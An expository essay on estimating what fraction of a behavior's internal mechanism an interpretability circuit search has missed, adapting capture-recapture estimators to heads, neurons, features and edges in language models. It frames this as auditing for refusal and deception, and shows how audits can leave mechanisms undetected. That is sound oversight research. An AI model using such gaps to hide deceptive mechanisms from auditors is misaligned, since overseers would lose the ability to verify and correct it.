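# Estimating How Much of a Behavior's Mechanism an Interpretability Search Has Missed

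## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible and what each contributes. A typical study takes one behavior, such as a language model's refusal of harmful requests, and lists the parts of the network that it finds produce it. People who audit models for safety would like to rely on such lists. A company might report that it has found and removed the parts that cause its model to deceive users, but the model could still deceive them if the search missed some. Geneticists and ecologists have long had the same problem with genes and animals, and both have statistical methods for estimating how many they have not yet found. It is much less clear that those methods work on the parts of a neural network.

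Suppose a search flags 30 components behind a model's refusals, where a component is any part of a network that a search can point to. The auditor disables all 30 and the model stops refusing. This shows at most that the model needs some of the 30 to refuse on the prompts the auditor tried. It doesn't show that the 30 are the whole mechanism, just as a car's failure to start without spark plugs doesn't show that its engine consists only of spark plugs. Other components may supply inputs to the 30, have effects too small to notice one at a time, matter only on a kind of prompt that nobody tried, or take over when another component fails.

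*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a list of this sort that grew as the search continued. The paper studies how small language models pick up a labeling rule from examples in the prompt. For instance, after seeing a dozen sentences with "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each compliment, the model labels the next sentence correctly. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads (the main kind of component in such studies), Gao and Gao first named 67 heads. Further screening brought the number to 79, and a study of prompts whose labels are ordinary words added 110 more, for 189. Nobody knows the true total, but if it were 189, the first list would have missed 122 heads, or 65%. That figure slightly overstates what the first search missed, because the last 110 heads matter when the label is a word, so part of the growth comes from widening the behavior being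 studied.

### What a circuit search looks at

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP blocks, made of many small units called neurons, process each position separately. Both heads and blocks read from the stream and add their output back to it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can therefore draw the model as a graph. The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and there is an edge wherever one node's output feeds another. A circuit is the part of that graph that produces a particular behavior.

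Heads and neurons may not be the right units to count, though they are convenient because designers built them into the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that respond to something recognizable. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit of that layer, called a latent, is a candidate feature.

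The researcher picks the number of latents before training starts, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the true number as a separate unknown. This makes the auditor's problem harder for features than for heads, because an auditor can miss at most 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B, but nobody knows how many features there are to find.

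To find out which components matter, researchers interfere with them. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its value on some other input. Activation patching is a more careful version, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three passes through the model. The researcher first runs a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and stores every activation. The second pass uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", which calls for a different answer. The third runs the clean prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, that component carries some of the relevant information. A search repeats this over many components and pairs of prompts and keeps the components whose effect exceeds a threshold.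 These components form the circuit. Finally, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how well the behavior survives, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

Automated searches follow the same outline. The best known is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works through the graph and deletes every edge whose removal barely changes the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of all the edges at once, which takes less compute but is less accurate. Neither method tries every possible circuit, and no method could on a sizeable model, since the number of subsets of 1,152 heads has 347 digits. Searches therefore score individual components and build the circuit from those scores, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out.

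The search can miss components because the threshold removes weak ones, the prompts exercise only part of the mechanism, or the method overlooks a whole class of components. Conmy and colleagues report that automated searches systematically missed "negative" components, which work against the behavior. Even when the objective was to match the full model's output, the search recovered them only at very small thresholds.

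### Screens and traps

In a genetic screen, a geneticist breaks genes at random and looks for organisms that have lost a trait, to find out which genes the trait needs. Rahn-Lee, Byrne and colleagues (2015), in *A Genetic Strategy for Probing the Functional Diversity of Magnetosome Formation*, ran one on a bacterium that grows magnetic crystals and lines up with a magnetic field. They damaged the cells' DNA with ultraviolet light or a chemical, let the cells grow, and poured the culture over a magnetized column, which held back the magnetic cells and let the others through. After four rounds, they picked colonies that had stayed non-magnetic and sequenced their DNA to find the damage. Excluding mutants that had lost long stretches of DNA, they found 26 with damage in ten genes. Five had damage in *mamB*, while *mad1* and *mad6* were each damaged in only one mutant. Since the screen hit two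 genes only once, it may well have missed others entirely, and counts like these can be used to estimate how many.

Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and fish again another day. The larger the share of marked fish in the second catch, the larger the share of the lake's fish the first catch probably took. Ecologists can therefore use the overlap to estimate how many fish both catches missed, provided that being caught once does not change a fish's chances of being caught again and that no group of fish always avoids the net. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that the method has also been used to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase and the number of academic articles on a topic. For the auditor, one complete search of the network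 (a run) corresponds to a day's fishing, and a component that two runs both flag corresponds to a marked fish in the second catch.

### The fraction missed

Write S_obs for the number of components that belong to the behavior and that the search has found at least once. Write f0 for the number that belong to it and that the search has found zero times. The quantity the auditor wants is

fraction missed = f0 / (S_obs + f0)

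If a search has found 30 components and missed 10, the fraction missed is 10/40, or 25%. If it has missed 30, the fraction is 50%. Geneticists usually quote the fraction found instead and call it saturation. The auditor can never directly observe f0, the number of unfound components, so later sections present estimators for it.

In a few cases, researchers do know the total. Tokunaga, Kokubu and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation and estimation of gene number in a biological pathway*, screened mouse cells for defects in a well-charted pathway that anchors proteins to the cell surface. A toxin killed the cells in which the pathway worked, so the survivors were the mutants. The 114 surviving clones had mutations in 20 of the 22 genes that the screen should have been able to detect, so the fraction missed was 2/22, or 9%. Returns diminished quickly, with the first 22 mutations covering 11 genes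 and the next 93 adding only nine. The fraction missed also depends on which genes are counted. The researchers left out three other genes in the pathway because losing them apparently does not protect a cell from the toxin. Including those genes raises the fraction missed to 5/25, or 20%.

People easily confuse the fraction missed with other measures of how good a search is, such as the rate of false finds. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task and found five whose effect held up on fresh data and exceeded that of comparable heads. Even for those five, the evidence that they served this task in particular was weak. A list can include false components and still miss real ones. False finds also distort the fraction missed, because they inflate S_obs. If six of the auditor's 30 components are false, the correct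 S_obs is 24, and with 10 unfound the fraction missed is 29% instead of 25%. In classification terms, false finds lower precision, while the fraction missed is one minus recall. Computing either precision or recall requires knowing the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained a model to contain a circuit they already knew for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

Faithfulness is the measure most likely to mislead an auditor, because a high score is easily mistaken for completeness. Gao and Gao left their 79 heads working and replaced the output of every other head at the point where the model answers. The model kept about 60% of its margin, which is its preference for the right label over the wrong one. With 189 heads it did better than the intact model, so by that standard the search was complete. Yet removing the remaining heads in the later layers raised the margin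 by 0.35 to 0.99 nats (units of natural-log probability), against an intact margin of 0.55 or 1.14 depending on the labels. Heads outside the list of 189 had therefore been reducing the margin. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers that contain the mechanism, which is fair if the aim is to reproduce the answer, but the list omits some heads that affect it.

Makou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repeating the search. They extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, and the circuits differed from run to run. In every model but the smallest, a core common to most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. An auditor who stopped at the core would report almost perfect faithfulness but would have left out every edge that varied. A guarantee of sufficiency doesn't show how much a search has missed either, because three heads may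 suffice even when thirty take part. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, show how to certify, at a chosen error rate, claims such as "at most three heads suffice to carry this information", and they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters.

The share of the behavior left unexplained can differ from the share of components missed, because some components do more than others. An auditor who finds 30 of 31 components has missed only 3% of them, but the missing one could account for half of the effect. Conversely, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that a sparse autoencoder might capture only 50%, or even 10%, of a model's features and still only slightly reduce the model's accuracy in predicting text. If so, a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found most features. This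 matters for deception, where a component active on one prompt in a million contributes almost nothing to an average but may be the one the auditor most wants to find.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply capture-recapture, or the related methods for counting unseen species, to the components of a neural network. Two papers provide some of what such a study would need. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared nine autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. About 35% of the latents appeared in just one of the nine. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. In ecology, finding a third of the species in only one of nine samples would raise the question of how many species were in none. *Mechanistic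 Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as estimating each component's average importance over many prompts, and notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty for the circuits they publish. It addresses how much the results vary, which is a necessary step, but does not estimate how many components are missing.

Other fields have gone further. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) uses twelve species estimators from biology to estimate how much of a program automated testing could ever reach. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) estimates how many liturgical chants are still missing from a catalogue. In AI, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a language model can state beyond those it has already produced, though it examines the model's output rather than its internals.

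The most closely related work is Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026). An AI agent acts by calling software tools, and several logs record the calls, but every log loses some. Theodoro used the overlap between the logs to estimate the total number of actions, including those missing from every log. On a live test system, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had integrity problems. Counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300, too few to show that the method met its 90% target. The method did much worse in simulations where Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for only the actions that one of the logs could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

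Using these estimators on circuits is therefore still a proposal, and they may well fail in the same way. Two circuit searches that share a method are probably less independent than two logs, because if a head's effect is too weak for one search to detect, the other will likely miss it too.

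## Deciding what counts as a component of the behavior

To estimate what fraction of the components behind refusal a search has missed, an auditor first has to define the total. That means deciding what a component is, how large an effect it must have to count, and which prompts and measurements define refusal. An ecologist estimating the number of fish in a lake rarely has to define the unit being counted. In Tokunaga and colleagues' mouse-cell screen, the fraction missed was 9% or 20%, depending on whether three extra genes counted. In a neural network, reasonable choices can change the fraction much more.

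### Heads, neurons and connections

Heads are the easiest unit to count because an auditor can list and test them all. An auditor could in principle do the same for MLP blocks, neurons and connections, though there are many more neurons and connections. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of neurons in five models of two to four billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counted connections in smaller models, as did Makou and colleagues.

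| Unit | How many there are | Is there a full list? | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 156 in GPT-2 small; 234 to 1,188 in the five larger models | Yes | Mahale; Li and Subramani |
| Connections between them | 32,491 in GPT-2 small; 1,324 to 80,581 in Pythia models | Yes | Mahale; Makou and colleagues |
| Neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 in the five larger models | Yes | Li and Subramani |
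| Features | As many as the researcher builds into the autoencoder | Only of those the autoencoder learned | |
| Directions | Infinitely many | No | |

A short, complete list is a strong argument for heads and blocks. The argument against them is that they may be too coarse to belong to any one behavior. Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and kept the top 10% for each example. They then checked how much of each example's circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half of the examples. With their main scoring method, the median was 88.6% for heads and blocks, so the same parts kept turning up. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. An auditor who found every head and block behind refusal might simply have found the machinery the model uses for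 everything. (The result says less about heads than about blocks, which made up over 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models.)

Neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task, since removing a task's own neurons damaged it far more than removing another task's neurons did. But the median share of recurring neurons was only 3.9%. If refusal behaves like these tasks, "the refusal neurons" would be a largely different set for each prompt, and the auditor would have to say how often a neuron must take part before it counts as a component.

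Treating connections as the components is the strictest choice. An auditor who lists a head implicitly includes everything it sends to later layers, even signals unrelated to the behavior, so a list of heads can look complete when the list of connections is far from complete. Makou and colleagues measured this effect by first keeping only the connections their search had selected, then keeping every connection leaving any component with at least one selected connection. The second version raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

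### Features depend on the dictionary

The argument for using features is that each is more likely than a head or neuron to correspond to one recognizable thing. This argument has weakened a little. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), circuits made of neurons perform as well as equally sparse circuits made of autoencoder features. Neurons are also better units for counting, because an autoencoder's dictionary (the set of latents it learns) depends on its training as well as on the model being studied.

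In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights, which read the activations, and by decoder weights, which rebuild them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.) The shared fraction was 42% with about 33,000 latents on a small Pythia model and 30% with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. On the Pythia model, autoencoders with more latents shared a smaller fraction of them. Many of the unshared latents had sensible explanations, so an auditor can't dismiss them all as noise.

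A dictionary's size also affects what its features represent. Paulo and Belrose note that a large dictionary may have several specific features in place of one general feature in a small dictionary. A feature for words starting with L can fail to activate on "lion" because another feature already covers that word. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for requests about weapons, and a larger one splits it into guns, explosives and poisons. With the larger dictionary, an auditor who has found only the features for guns and explosives has missed one of three, although the model is the same whichever dictionary is used.

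In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement feature by feature. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

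These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the weights that rebuild the activations. Raising their similarity threshold lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every type of autoencoder they tried. So even the judgment that two runs found the same feature depends on the choice of threshold.

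An auditor could look for a type of autoencoder whose runs agree. An older design, which penalizes the total activation instead of allowing a fixed number of active latents, had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), and 81% were stable. But it captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design at about the same number of active latents. Agreement also doesn't prove completeness, since two dictionaries can agree perfectly and leave out the same things. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share leveled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

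There is some evidence for leaving the unstable latents out of the count. Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Explanations of the unstable latents mostly concerned word fragments, capitals and punctuation, which makes them poor candidates for a mechanism of deception. However, an average over ordinary text can hide the effect of a latent that matters only on rare prompts.

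The same researchers also offer an explanation for why these latents appear with some seeds and not others. They built artificial data from 80 features that each had their own direction and 20 features that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane has infinitely many pairs of axes and each autoencoder learned a different pair. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different seeds spanned much the same region. This suggests counting the dimensions of the region instead of the latents in it. Counting dimensions would also help when the components are directions, since there are infinitely many of those. Researchers disagree, for example, about how many directions control refusal. But the region in GPT-2 was large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole activation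 space.

Attention heads are therefore the safer unit for a first audit, with neurons as a finer check. Someone who counts features should name the dictionary and report the fraction missed as a fraction of its latents. A figure of 10% would then not include anything the dictionary itself fails to represent.

### The smallest effect that counts

Almost every part of a network affects almost everything downstream of it, at least slightly. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, shows this more fully than any study of a language model has. He studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. In earlier work, he had traced the effects of 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the best biological labels. This time he traced every feature at layer 5 that met a minimum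 rate of activity, 4,065 of the autoencoder's 4,608.

He set each feature to zero in turn, ran the rest of the model on 20 cells, and measured the change in every feature at three later layers. He recorded an edge when the change was larger than half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d above 0.5) and scored above 0.7 for consistency. The work took 17.7 hours on a laptop and produced 1,393,850 edges. The average feature had 343 edges, and only eight features had none.

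The threshold determines how many features count as components. The population is 4,057 if a feature needs only one edge to count, 759 if it needs more than 500, and 72 if it needs more than 1,000. If a search had found only 60 of those 72 features, it would be correct to say that it missed 17% of the population by the strictest standard, 92% by the middle one, or 98.5% by the loosest.

About 46% of the study's 4,065 features matched no known biological pathway. A search restricted to labeled features would miss all of them, however strong their effects and however often it was repeated. Eight of the 20 features with the most edges had no label, including the third-ranked feature, which had 1,951 edges.

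Those eight make up 40%, slightly less than the share of unlabeled features overall, though Kendiukhov treats them as a striking sign of bias. Whether a feature has a label seems to have little to do with how connected it is. Even so, a label-based search would miss the most connected features about as often as the others. Researchers run the same risk if they look for deception only among latents whose automatic descriptions mention lying.

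The paper also reports a 27-fold increase over the 52,116 edges from the 30 selected features, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the earlier tracing used 200 cells and 12 later layers, while this one used 20 cells and three layers. Effect sizes estimated from only 20 cells are noisy, so features and edges near a cutoff could easily fall on the other side of it in a repeat. The results all come from one layer of one biological model. The edges lead to other features rather than to an output, so 4,057 is the number of features that affect something later in the network, and presumably fewer affect any particular behavior.

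Measurement noise sets a lower limit on the auditor's threshold. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated interventions on groups of neurons with a different batch size and found that the largest shift in measured effects ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.) A threshold below that would fill the list with components whose measured effects are only numerical error. The purpose of the audit sets an upper limit. If a change of one logit is enough to turn a refusal into compliance on a borderline prompt, a threshold of two logits is too high.

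A low threshold admits many weak components, which are also the hardest to find, so the estimate of what is missing depends on the least reliable data. A high threshold gives a steadier estimate, but only for the stronger components. Makou and colleagues tried thresholds spaced a factor of about 2.5 apart. Moving one step up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two to three, but changed their main measure of how the circuits behaved (how well connections found on one kind of input helped on others) by at most 5.5 percentage points. The number of components is thus much more sensitive to the threshold than this measure is, which is a good reason to report the fraction missed at several thresholds.

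It also gives an auditor room to pick a flattering threshold, even unintentionally. In one experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and at first counted a subset of them as effective only if it removed half of the model's margin. No subset did, so he switched to a threshold relative to the effect of all 12 together. He disclosed the change. An auditor should fix the threshold before running the search.

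### The prompts and the measurement

Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification. If a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that whether connections seem indispensable to this task can depend on whether it is treated as a single behavior. In GPT-2, they identified three connections that got 86.7% of the answers right with every other connection switched off. When they barred their search from using those three, it could no longer find a circuit that did the task well, so the three seemed indispensable. But when they split the prompts by the order in which the names appear, the search found sparse circuits for each order that worked well without any of the three.

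Refusal is surely more mixed than this. An auditor who pools requests about weapons, self-harm and copyright may get a list of components that fits the pooled requests but is wrong for every individual topic. Defining refusal separately for each topic avoids this problem but requires more searches, with less data for each.

The measurement matters at least as much. Mahale ran automated searches on the same task in GPT-2 small under every combination of settings he could justify from published code, varying the search objective, ablation type, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. He then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most common statement (41%) located the behavior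 in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) located it in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time.

Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but only to 59%. Fixing the seed made almost no difference. Some of the disagreement was about circuit size, which the statements mentioned. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed 27% of the time. A third of the circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of answers right, roughly the same as guessing between two names. These smallest circuits are more like failed searches than rival explanations. The results also come from only one task in one small model.

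Mahale's four metrics should not be expected to agree, because they measure different things. Sufficiency measures what a circuit can do alone, and comprehensiveness measures what the model loses without it. The logit difference compares the scores of the right and wrong names, while KL divergence measures how far the model's whole distribution over next words has moved. A head that makes the model refuse more politely would count as a component under KL divergence, but probably not under a measure that compares the scores for "Sure" and "Sorry". That comparison is better for an audit of whether the model refuses at all, but it can miss refusals that begin with other words, so the auditor would want to check it against complete answers.

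Whether a neuron counts as a component also depends on the value used to replace its activation. Yavuz asked a small Qwen model to choose a country's capital from two options and identified 12 neurons that mattered. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But when he replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries, the margin hardly changed. The neurons produced nearly the same output for every question. They helped the model answer questions of this form but apparently carried no information specific to a capital such as Paris.

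Components that handle a question's two-option format belong to the behavior if it is defined as answering two-option questions about capitals, but not if it is defined as knowing that the capital of France is Paris. What counts also depends on the value used to replace a component's output during testing. For refusal, the natural replacement is the component's value on a similar but harmless request, because that picks out components that respond to harm. Replacing outputs with zero would also pick out components the model needs to produce any sensible answer.

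### When several circuits fit

Even after the auditor has settled all of this, there may be no single circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every possible explanation and test each against the field's usual criteria. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the network's behavior without error, and each could be read as a logical procedure in about 536 valid ways on average. Starting from a procedure and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique answer either, since there were 159 perfect ways to map a procedure onto the network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

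Chen and colleagues found that this also happens in GPT-2, not only in toy networks. They searched for a circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each got every answer right with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either one. Removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. Each circuit therefore passes both of the usual tests, and an auditor who found one would have no hint that the other existed.

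Their explanation is roughly that the model's answer depends on a sum of contributions from tens of thousands of edges, and that so many subsets of those edges are possible that some will add up to nearly the same total while sharing few edges. As long as the model prefers the right answer by some margin, a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer.

If so, alternatives should be most common where the margin is small, and Yavuz's results fit that. He asked three small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question he selected 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 subsets, replacing their values with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). Replacing all 12 usually changed the answer to that of the first step, such as from Scar to Simba, and often a few were enough. In 17 of 28 cases, two groups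 with no neuron in common each changed the answer on their own. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model's margin was below 4 logits and 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds for refusal, borderline requests will seem to have more interchangeable mechanisms than flagrant ones.

Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are really different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues think they mostly aren't, because circuits they had extracted from rare and common words worked almost equally well on both. Mahale disagrees, because his circuits got different examples right and their agreement was barely above chance at every size. Both could be right about their own circuits, since Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale changed nearly everything. A stricter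 definition of the behavior leaves fewer circuits that satisfy it. With one search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of its edges when the search only had to get the name right, and 34% when it had to match the model's full output.

All of this affects what "missed" means. Chen and colleagues ran one set of 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point. The circuits had 987 edges on average. Only 20 edges appeared in all of them, and 6,560 appeared in at least one. If the mechanism is the part that every working circuit shares, a typical search missed nothing. If it is everything that appears in any working circuit, a typical search missed 85%, and more searches would probably have raised that figure. (With the penalty for overlap, the shared part shrank to 11 edges and the total grew to 7,382.)

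A researcher who wants to know how the model can do the task may need only one circuit. An auditor who wants to be sure the model can no longer deceive anyone needs something closer to the full total, because any route left intact might still allow deception. But that total had already reached a fifth of GPT-2's edges after 20 searches, and the auditor would learn little about deception in particular from a list that long.

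The auditor can avoid most of this by asking about components one at a time instead of about circuits. The auditor chooses a replacement method, a measurement, a threshold and a set of prompts. A component belongs to the behavior if replacing its output changes the measurement by at least the threshold, on average over those prompts. For instance, the population might be every head in Qwen3-4B that meets this standard: replacing the head's output with its value on a matched harmless request lowers the refusal margin by at least 0.5 logits, averaged over 500 harmful requests. Each of the 1,152 heads either meets the standard or doesn't, so there is exactly one correct list, and testing every head could in principle produce it.

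The drawback is that parts that can substitute for one another may not count as components. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three key connections from the intact model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, so testing the connections one at a time would exclude all three. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%.

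## Repeating the search and recording what each run finds

A single run of the search gives no information about how many components it missed. The number of components it can be expected to flag is the number involved in the behavior multiplied by their average capture probability (the chance that a run flags a component that truly belongs to the behavior), and one run can't separate the two. If a run flags 30 heads, refusal might involve exactly 30 heads, all of which the search finds, or it might involve 300, each with a 10% chance of being found. The expected result is 30 in both cases.

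A second run on fresh prompts can distinguish these cases. If there are 30 heads and the search never misses one, the second run will flag the same 30. If there are 60 heads and the search has a 50% chance of finding each, about 15 of the first 30 should reappear. If there are 300 heads and the chance is 10%, about three should reappear. This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that every head is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true of a neural network.

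The auditor therefore runs the search many times, changes something at random each time, and keeps a table with a row for each component and a column for each run. A small invented example looks like this:

| Component | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Head B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Head C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Head D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
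| Head E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Heads D and E are singletons (found exactly once), so f1 = 2. Head C is the only doubleton (found exactly twice), so f2 = 1. A head that belongs to the behavior but that all four runs missed would have a row of zeros, and the auditor wants to know how many such rows there are. Recording each component's score as well as the 1 or 0 lets the auditor rebuild the table at a different threshold without searching again. If a run never tested a component, its cell should stay blank, because a zero would count as a miss.

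### What to change between runs

Capture-recapture assumes that the population stays the same between samples, so the auditor can vary only what the definition of the behavior leaves open. The example definition in the previous section fixed the replacement method, the measurement, the threshold and a pool of 500 harmful requests. Each run can use a random sample of 50 requests from that pool. Switching the measurement to KL divergence for one run would change which heads count as part of the mechanism, so a run that left out a head might be correct to do so.

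| What changes | What the runs sample | Is the population still the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from one pool | Components that different examples of the behavior bring out | Yes |
| Counterfactual inputs of one kind | Components that respond to different versions of the same contrast | Yes |
| Random seed | Results of any chance step in the search | Yes |
| Search algorithm | Components that some methods detect and others overlook | Yes, if the definition stays fixed |
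| Ablation type | Components under different definitions of an effect | No |
| Which other components are switched off | Components that matter only when a substitute is missing | No, unless the definition includes them |

When counterfactual inputs vary between runs, an auditor should fix the kind and strength of the corruption and change only the particular input. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* describes an experiment that corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's representation of each token. The set of important components changed as the noise grew from 0.01 to 5.

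Changing the ablation type can drastically change a circuit's measured accuracy. In the three largest models that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits got 88% to 96% of answers right when everything outside them took its values from corrupted prompts. The same circuits got under 1% right when everything outside them was set to zero, so runs with different ablation types belong in separate tables.

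Using several search algorithms can expose components that one of them always overlooks, but low overlap between algorithms may just mean that one of them finds circuits poorly. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching, at equal circuit sizes. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (edges in both circuits divided by edges in either), was 0.60 in the smallest model and 0.28 in the largest. However, in the four larger models the EAP-IG circuits got only 2% to 15% of answers right. Two algorithms can also share a weakness, a problem covered in the section on overlap between searches.

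A new seed can change the result only if the search involves chance. In Chen and colleagues' 20 searches, different random starting points produced very different circuits, whereas in Mahale's experiments the seed hardly mattered. A deterministic search on the same prompts returns the same list every time, so repeating it adds no information. After ten runs, every component in the table would have a count of ten, there would be no singletons, and any estimator would put the number of missing components at zero.

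Bootstrap resampling falls in between. It draws each run's prompts from the existing set with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. This shows how much the list depends on particular prompts, but it can't reveal a component that matters only on prompts the auditor never collected. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports an extreme example in which 100 bootstrap runs on a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small all returned the same circuit. Yet that circuit disagreed with the full model on 8% of inputs, so it probably lacked something the model uses.

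### How many prompts each run needs

The number of prompts in a run affects both how many real components it misses and how many false ones it flags, because measured effects vary between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

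Suppose a head counts if replacing its output lowers the refusal margin by at least 0.5 logits on average. One head has a true average effect of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. If the errors are roughly normal, a run on 50 prompts will flag it about 99% of the time, and a run on five prompts about 77% of the time. A second head has a true average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so it shouldn't count. A run on 50 prompts will almost never flag it, but a run on five will do so about 13% of the time. Very small runs are therefore a poor way to add columns to the table.

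With 1,152 heads and 500 requests, the auditor could skip sampling and test every head on every request in 576,000 passes through the model. Repeated searches are more useful for connections and neurons. Testing all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts would take about 16 million passes, and larger models have many more connections.

### How much circuits change between runs

The bootstrap experiment ran the EAP-IG search on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. It covered three tasks: the name task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. Two bootstrap runs had an average overlap of 0.56 across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task with reported figures,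 only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 reached that threshold. The others ranged from 0.33 to 0.69.

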